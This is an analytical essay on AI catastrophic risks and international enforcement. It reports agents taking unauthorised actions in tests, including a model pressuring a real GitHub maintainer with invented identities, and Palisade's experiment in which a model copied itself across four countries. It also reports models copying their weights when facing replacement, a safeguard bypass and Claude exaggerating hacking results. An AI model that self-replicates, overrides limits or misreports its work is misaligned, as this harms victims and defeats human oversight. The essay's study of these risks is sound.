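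In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Hindustan Times counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the Associated Press reports, Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network but invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, an American-owned platform, into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's review found that it was very hard to turn the model away from this attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people. It is worrying that the model ignored instructions, but the testers could still end the run.

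AI systems have gained unauthorised access to foreign computer systems more than once. Nobody has documented an AI system that survived a determined attempt to shut it down, or one that caused catastrophic harm.

Industry critics blame the incidents on poor security at the companies, and OpenAI's own figures partly support this view. When OpenAI placed its models inside the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. Monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If these findings are right, the company could have prevented much of this with tools it already had, and its home government could have required it to use them. The incidents are therefore good evidence for domestic safety rules and for a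 duty to warn foreign victims quickly. Whether the home state is also legally responsible is a separate question. A case for coercion between states would require a government that refused to impose such rules, or an AI system for which they no longer worked.

Incident totals are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count of 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents per day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. METR and the Centre are plainly counting different things, and neither total measures how serious the incidents were. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot and possibly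 the last on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

### Copies that outlive a shutdown

A system needs computers that somebody else controls to survive its developer's decision to switch it off. A few incidents hint that agents are gaining access to such computers. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a customer's workspace at another cloud company, Modal, as a base. But agents can usually use other people's computers only until the owner notices.

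AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, breaks self-replication into skills such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights, installing the copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The institute tests each skill separately in a sealed environment, mostly with simulated cloud providers and payment services. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported in December 2025 that success on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

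That is a steep rise in component skills, but AISI cautions that a model probably needs all of them to replicate and might still fail to combine them. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

A few months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a computer, install a working AI model on it, and start that model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16 per cent, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did in 33 per cent of runs. These rates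 exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82.

Claude and GPT installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. The best-performing version of Qwen copied its own weights in 33 per cent of runs.

In one trial, the researchers started a Qwen model on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy spread to a machine in Finland in the same way, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. According to Euronews (2026), this alarms people who have to stop cyberattacks because shutting down one infected computer is no longer enough.

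Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, warns in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI may soon be impossible for anyone to shut down, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers worldwide. His experiment does not test that claim, because nobody was trying to shut the copies down. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, which is why a critic in the same article compares such test environments to soft jelly. The four machines in the chain also had expensive graphics processors able to run the model, which most vulnerable computers lack, and the agents were following an instruction to replicate.

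In two studies that Air and colleagues cite, models tried to copy themselves without such an instruction. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested did so under operational pressure. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers set up both situations, so the results do not contradict AISI's finding about spontaneous attempts, but they make it less reassuring.

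A rough calculation, which is not in the Palisade paper, shows what survival would depend on. Suppose each copy can attack *n* suitable machines before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*. On average it then leaves *n* × *s* new copies, and the population grows only if

*n* × *s* > 1.

Epidemiologists use the same threshold for an infection. In Palisade's tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs from the first machine, 9 per cent from the second and 6 per cent from the third. At 6 per cent, each copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one new copy on average. If each attempt took just under an hour, as a step in the chain from Canada to India did, the copy would need about 15 hours without interruption. The success rate would be far lower against a well-defended network, and a quick response would reduce the number of attempts. But many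 owners monitor their machines poorly, and the rise in success rates from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months suggests that they may not stay low.

A determined shutdown would affect both numbers. Cloud companies would close accounts, owners would repair the flaw, and governments would order infected machines disconnected. A state that refused to take part could keep *n* high on its own territory, which would give its neighbours the kind of complaint that the argument for enforcement needs. The danger to them would still depend on what the copies were doing. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who argue that a model's aims, persistence and access to tools matter far more than its ability to start another copy. A copy of an open-weight model also adds little to what anyone can already download and run.

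### Takeover by a superintelligence

Scher and colleagues believe that humanity could probably survive the wars, attacks and oppression that people might carry out with AI. They treat a takeover by AI as a different kind of danger because nobody could reverse it.

Their argument starts with the failures of existing models. Users can still get models to produce material that developers tried to block. Models also cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. If companies cannot fix these faults in systems they have time to study, Scher and colleagues see little reason to expect better results with artificial superintelligence. They add that AI systems that can do AI research might produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. The hardest control problems would then appear only when mistakes could no longer be corrected.

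*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses an analogy from evolution to explain how training could go wrong. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy, but their descendants also consume sweeteners that contain none. Training might likewise leave an ASI with preferences that matched its developers' wishes only while training lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of human extinction on this mismatch. An ASI could kill people without bearing them ill will. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might do so to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

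On this account, a foreign government could not protect its citizens by keeping the system out, and the host government could not protect anyone by cutting the power, because a system that planned much better than its operators would have prepared for that. Step 5 follows from the system's ability, so the argument depends little on steps 3 and 4.

Critics can point out that no known system has behaved as though it had such a plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. They argued, got in one another's way, and stopped when their runs ended. Defenders of the takeover argument can answer that it requires only an aim that people did not choose and enough ability to pursue it past every obstacle. The incident supports the claim about aims, because the agents overrode limits that they recognised, but it is much weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would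 do.

The disagreement is largely about whether people will keep surviving AI failures for long enough to make the systems safe. OpenAI responded to the attack with closer monitoring and with training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. Anthropic says its newer models are less prone to destructive actions than Mythos 5. If this cycle of failure and repair continues as systems improve, an ASI might be reasonably safe when it arrives. Yudkowsky and the researchers at his institute expect the cycle to break, because the first serious failure of an ASI would leave nobody to repair it. No experiment on a weaker system can settle this, so Uuk and colleagues say their review neither replaces nor disqualifies the theoretical argument.

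Critics also question whether an AI takeover would lead to extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways an AI might kill every human being. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that this was possible but extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a bigger threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The AI would also need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, deceive people into helping, and keep its machines running with nobody left to maintain them.

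The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that this treats extinction as a single event. It argued that an AI that had taken control could set one part of the population against another, as human rulers have done in many genocides, and could take as long as it needed to kill everyone. This reply is strong if the AI has permanent control, but it assumes the takeover that the critics doubt.

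RAND's question is narrower than the argument about enforcement requires. If half of humanity died, or if humanity lost the ability to govern itself, it would be a catastrophe for every state even if billions of people survived. The study is therefore stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's certainty that everyone would die than against the fear of a takeover. Vermeer takes the risk seriously but does not think that shutting down AI research is the answer.

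Even in a takeover scenario, location matters until the artificial superintelligence exists, because its developers have to train it somewhere, on thousands of chips that other governments may be able to find. Anyone who expects a takeover will therefore want to act against the data centre while the system inside is still weak and has harmed nobody. Those who fear only that an AI will spread copies of itself can wait until a copy turns up abroad, and begin by asking the government there to disconnect it.

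## Biological and cyber attacks made easier by AI

Misuse of AI can lead to catastrophe even if no system escapes human control. An AI model can give someone who wants to do harm the knowledge or skill they lacked. The model may work as its developers intended, except that the attacker has bypassed its safeguards. Governments that fear an escaped AI can concentrate on the few data centres able to train one, but far more people could misuse AI, and many of them live in countries whose police would willingly arrest them.

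Biological attacks reach other countries by contagion, and cyber attacks reach them over the internet.

### Diseases made on purpose

The most worrying attackers are small groups or individuals who want to kill as many people as possible. Governments have run far larger weapons programmes, but they have a reason not to release a contagious disease, because it could spread back to their own country. That risk would not deter a cult that welcomes the end of the world. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, tried to use biological weapons in Japan in the early 1990s. It had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed nobody. In 1995 it instead released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

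Biological attackers have to obtain dangerous material, do skilled laboratory work, make enough of the pathogen and release it before the police notice. AI could help mainly by replacing an expert they cannot hire or trust. But much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by watching others and find hard to put into words, so a chatbot that does very well in virology exams may still teach it poorly.

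Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

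Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 stages, 21 of which were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group.

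Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people, modestly helping them or more than doubling their chance of success.

The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

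A modest advantage on each task could matter because an attack requires several tasks in a row, so the advantages would multiply. If three tasks were independent and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). The same calculation with the low and high ends of the range gives 0.4 and 18. This calculation is not in the paper, and the trial showed no such gain over the full sequence.

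The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA fragments, and they did not have to hide, so in some ways their task was easier than an attacker's. They also practised separate skills, so even the few who finished did not show that they could run a whole project. But a trained biologist would probably get more out of the same models, because a novice often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

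A bigger limitation is that the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a trial of similar size with models from 2026, so the newer evidence comes mostly from the developers.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its system card (a published safety assessment) of 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June, but *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that release, described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic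 also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The CB-1 verdicts sound more alarming than the trial's results. The models had improved in the meantime, but companies' caution may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic says it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", and a company can sensibly take that precaution without proof that any novice would succeed.

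The most recent evidence on the CB-2 threshold comes from November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on harmless stand-ins for weapons research, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have met the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* raises a related concern about Mythos 5.1, that the judgement depended on labour-intensive exercises with people, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

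Safeguards reduce the danger only while they are on. Fable, the version of these models that Anthropic sells to the public, blocks most biology research requests. But *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for 11 months. In September Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026). The announcement suggests that trained scientists deserve at least as much attention as the novices in the trial, though it does not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

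How far the harm from a successful biological attack spread would depend on how contagious the agent was. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so most victims would be near the place of release. A contagious and deadly virus would satisfy the first two premises of the argument for enforcement.

### Attacks over the internet

The attackers here are criminals who want money and governments that want secrets or a way to disrupt an enemy. Both existed long before AI, but a capable model gives them more skilled labour that works quickly and around the clock. People choose the target and give the orders, unlike in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents chose the target.

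Britain's AISI measures this skill with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the April 2026 results a step up from earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles.

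By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in factories and power plants, so success there is closer to causing physical damage than stealing files is.

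The simulated networks had no security staff monitoring them or active defences. Real companies have both, though they are often weak. A model that succeeds 6 times in 10 against an undefended network might almost always fail against a bank and still succeed against a small hospital. An attacker who can run thousands of attempts cheaply doesn't need a high success rate.

The clearest real case came before these tests, in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, the hackers persuaded Claude that they worked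 for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in attacks on about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies around the world.

Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic says in its full report that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up credentials that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims. The attribution to China and the estimate of Claude's share of the work come from Anthropic, which had the logs but also sells Claude.

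The model in this case was American, the hackers were working for China if Anthropic is right, and the victims were in several countries. A foreign government that wanted to stop the hackers from using Claude needed the cooperation of an American company and had no reason to coerce China. Anthropic closed the accounts on its own. China's responsibility for sponsoring the hackers is a separate matter, and governments already respond to state hacking with indictments and sanctions. If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no company could have cut off its access by closing accounts.

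It is harder to see how a cyber attack would become catastrophic. NotPetya, the malicious software that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. It was one of the most expensive cyber attacks in history, but the damage was a tiny fraction of Bostrom's threshold of losing half of world output for a decade. An attack that kept power and water off across a large region for months could kill enormous numbers of people, but nobody has come close to carrying one out. It would also probably look like an act of war, and the risk of armed retaliation may be as serious as the damage itself. For now, the cyber model easily satisfies the premise about borders but gives only weak support to the premise about scale.

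### Keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands

Hendrycks and colleagues answer both threats with nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a weapon away from those who do not yet have it. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence Strategy* they want governments to deter one another with threats of sabotage, but terrorists may have nothing that a threat could reach. They draw on the ways in which governments limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and three of their measures bear directly on misuse:

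- Governments would control advanced chips much as they control enriched uranium. They would license sales, keep track of where the chips go, and perhaps require chips that stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden place.
- Developers would guard model weights against hackers, spies and disloyal staff.
- Developers would not publish the weights of models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, and would check customers before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities.

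Chip controls are least effective against small groups, which need only a few chips to run a model that somebody else has trained. The controls can still slow down a developer who would otherwise train a dangerous model and publish it. They therefore affect terrorists only indirectly, by restraining countries and companies.

A country can improve the security of AI model weights without anyone else's permission, and other countries benefit too, but the task is large. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei described flaws on this scale as typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. If so, a determined spy agency could probably have stolen many companies' weights, and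 some may still be easy to steal.

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing anything. In a technique called distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Secure servers don't prevent this, because the questions come through the same access that ordinary users have.

Limits on release face the most serious obstacle, because other developers publish models that are nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Neither estimate is specific to biology or hacking, where the gaps could be wider or narrower.

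A short lag between closed and open-weight models limits what restricting release can achieve. If a closed American model becomes dangerous in January and an open-weight model matches it in May, careful screening of the American company's customers gives defenders four months. They can use that time to repair software, but it is not nearly long enough to prepare for a new disease. After May, anyone can download the open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the company's screening protects people only against what its newest model can do that the open-weight one can't.

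Every developer able to make such a model would have to withhold it, because a single publisher could supply everyone. In this respect AI does resemble a weakest-link problem. But only a few companies are close enough to the frontier to matter, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Coercion over publication would therefore mostly mean one of those two governments pressuring the other, or everyone else pressuring both, and neither gives way easily.

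Before a developer publishes a model, outsiders may not know that it is dangerous. Once the weights are out, thousands of copies may exist within hours, and no sanction or air strike can recall them. This is a reason to require developers to test models before publishing them, and to use trade measures against countries that refuse to apply the rule. A strike on the data centre before publication would need strong evidence about a model that outsiders had not examined. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers could cooperate despite their rivalry, because terrorists threaten all of them. This makes countries a little more likely to consent to rules here than in a race for military power.

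### The American restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried a much blunter limit on access, against a US company, Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

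Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and describes it as an instruction to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as demanding a licence before any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Formally, foreigners could have used the models under licence, but Anthropic had no licence. It also could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody that night.

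Two weeks later the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could use a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they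 could already get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic made concessions before the controls ended. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more requests from ordinary programmers. It also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded officials.

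The legal basis was also weak. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that an export needs a licence, and has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those goods physically cross a border, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether anything does when a foreigner gets an answer from Fable. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

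According to the essay, the department could not convincingly reply that distillation lets foreigners extract the technology through their questions. The rules do not treat compiled software as a release of source code, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from one to the other. The essay also notes that the letter applied to the whole world a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. A company sued on 23 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

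The restriction does show that a government can cut off a closed model within hours, without an invasion or a treaty, if the company that runs it obeys. But the United States was acting against its own company to keep foreigners out, whereas international enforcement would involve foreign states acting against the country where the danger starts. The order also hurt American allies, who were not its target. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened their cyber capabilities. Countries that expect to lose a defensive tool without warning have a reason to develop their own or use an open-weight one, and either choice makes later control harder.

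### Defences that coerce nobody

The main alternative is for each country to protect itself. If domestic defences are good enough, the fourth premise is false and no country needs to coerce another over misuse.

Software offers the best case for this, because the same skill that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the owner, who can then repair it. Mozilla has worked with successive versions of Claude throughout 2026 to strengthen its Firefox browser. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results. Firefox therefore still had flaws to find, and each stronger model may expose some that the last one missed.

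The order of access therefore matters. If defenders get each model first, the open-weight lag gives them a few months to repair the flaws they find with it. Anthropic follows roughly this approach when it offers Mythos to vetted organisations and a more restricted version to everyone else. The approach works well for a browser that updates itself on hundreds of millions of computers, but much less well for a water company with twenty-year-old control software and no staff to replace it. Rich countries could help, without threatening anyone, by paying for repairs at home and abroad.

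Defenders against biological attacks have no equivalent of a software update. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first Western governments authorised a vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but by then about 1.5 million people had died by the official count. A faster or deadlier disease could do most of its damage before a vaccine arrived. Stockpiles help only against diseases that people have foreseen, and CB-2 is about new ones. Better masks, ventilation and early-warning systems would work against a wider range of diseases, and a country can buy them without consulting other countries.

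DNA-synthesis screening is meant to stop the attack earlier. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is valuable because AI advice cannot replace the physical material. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the DNA fragments, so their trial did not measure this obstacle. An attacker who had to order the fragments would face screening, though a capable model might help him look for ways around it.

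Screening DNA orders protects a country only partly if other countries neglect it. An attacker can order from a supplier in a country with no rules, make the pathogen there and infect people who then travel. Vaccines and masks still help the countries where those travellers arrive, but those countries' own screening laws do not prevent the attack. The case for international enforcement therefore still holds in biology, but there it supports putting pressure on a different target, governments that refuse to regulate DNA suppliers. Bostrom had this kind of pressure in mind when he compared such a state to one that shelters pirates. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with access to an AI model, and other countries could begin by refusing to sell equipment and chemicals to unregulated suppliers.

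## One state gaining dominance over the others

A government whose AI worked perfectly and was far better than anyone else's might build weapons that nobody could counter. It might then tell other governments which forces they may keep, whom they may trade with, and perhaps who may rule.

The danger here is a change in relative power. A government would have as much reason as its enemies to switch off its own AI if it learned the system was about to kill everyone, but only its enemies would want to stop an AI that was about to make it the dominant power. Other countries would take sides, since Japan and Iran would view an American lead very differently. Stopping the leader would also put the runner-up ahead, so when a rival demands a halt, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is concerned for everyone's safety or wants to win. States might still agree to a ban that bound them all, if each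 would rather give up its own chance of dominating than risk being dominated.

One state could dominate the others without killing anyone, and a mild hegemon might do little harm. Dominance leads to catastrophe if the dominant state destroys other governments, or if states go to war over who will dominate.

The threat model has four steps:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, so AI improves faster.
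2. A small lead in AI grows into a large one.
3. The leader turns its better AI into industrial and military superiority.
4. Rivals lose the means to resist.

### What makes a lead decisive

A state has a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom popularised, if its lead over a rival is so large that no defence, retaliation or alliance by the rival would make the state's losses from conquering or coercing it outweigh the gains. An ordinary lead only reduces the state's losses or makes victory more likely.

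America's lead over North Korea is enormous but not decisive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. The United States still cannot safely invade it, because North Korea could destroy cities in return.

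*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If AI instead spread gradually through the world's economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. With a "strategic monopoly", it also overturns the nuclear balance, a position they compare to that of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Only a strategic monopoly is decisive against every country. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance could be decisive against most countries, unless a nuclear power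 was willing to protect them.

RAND researchers place dominance among several dangers. Jim Mitre put a hypothetical case to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. He and his colleague Joel Predd had set out the five problems a month earlier. AGI might:

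- produce "wonder weapons" that suddenly give the first state to have them a large advantage;
- shift the global balance of power more broadly;
- help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction;
- create artificial entities that threaten global security on their own account;
- make relations between states less stable.

A state could gain dominance through a single weapons breakthrough, such as a way to disable an enemy's air defences. It could also do so without any new weapon, if AI made its factories and armed forces much more productive than any other state's. Instability can do damage even if no state becomes dominant.

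### Whether AI can speed up its own development

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Today most writers use the phrase for any rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was signed by Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. According to a summary by the research group GovAI, it warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and because AI systems can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

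Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. This share is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last and probably hardest parts.

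*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful test. The nine economists ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it depends on a loop. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if

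*r* × *e* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. *k* measures how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which a model gains about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining term, *e*, is the increase in research productivity from one extra point on this index. *e* has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

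To estimate *e*, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach it, the engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is only about 4 per cent a point.

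So the loop does not yet appear strong enough, but this is a rough estimate from very little data. It is also an average over 16 points, which would not show a recent rise, and there are signs of one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Two of the nine economists wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

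Several things could stop an intelligence explosion. More research ideas are of little use without the computing power to test them. Good training data may run short, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI rapidly approaches zero, so such growth is impossible as long as training a successor takes weeks. Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away towards infinity, and even that could alarm a rival government.

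### How a small lead might grow, or vanish

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of a few months can become a much larger lead in capability. Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it begins to double every month, the six-month lead grows to six doublings, and the leader becomes 64 times as capable, even though neither state has done anything better than the other. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn a modest lead into a decisive one, as Chan and colleagues fear.

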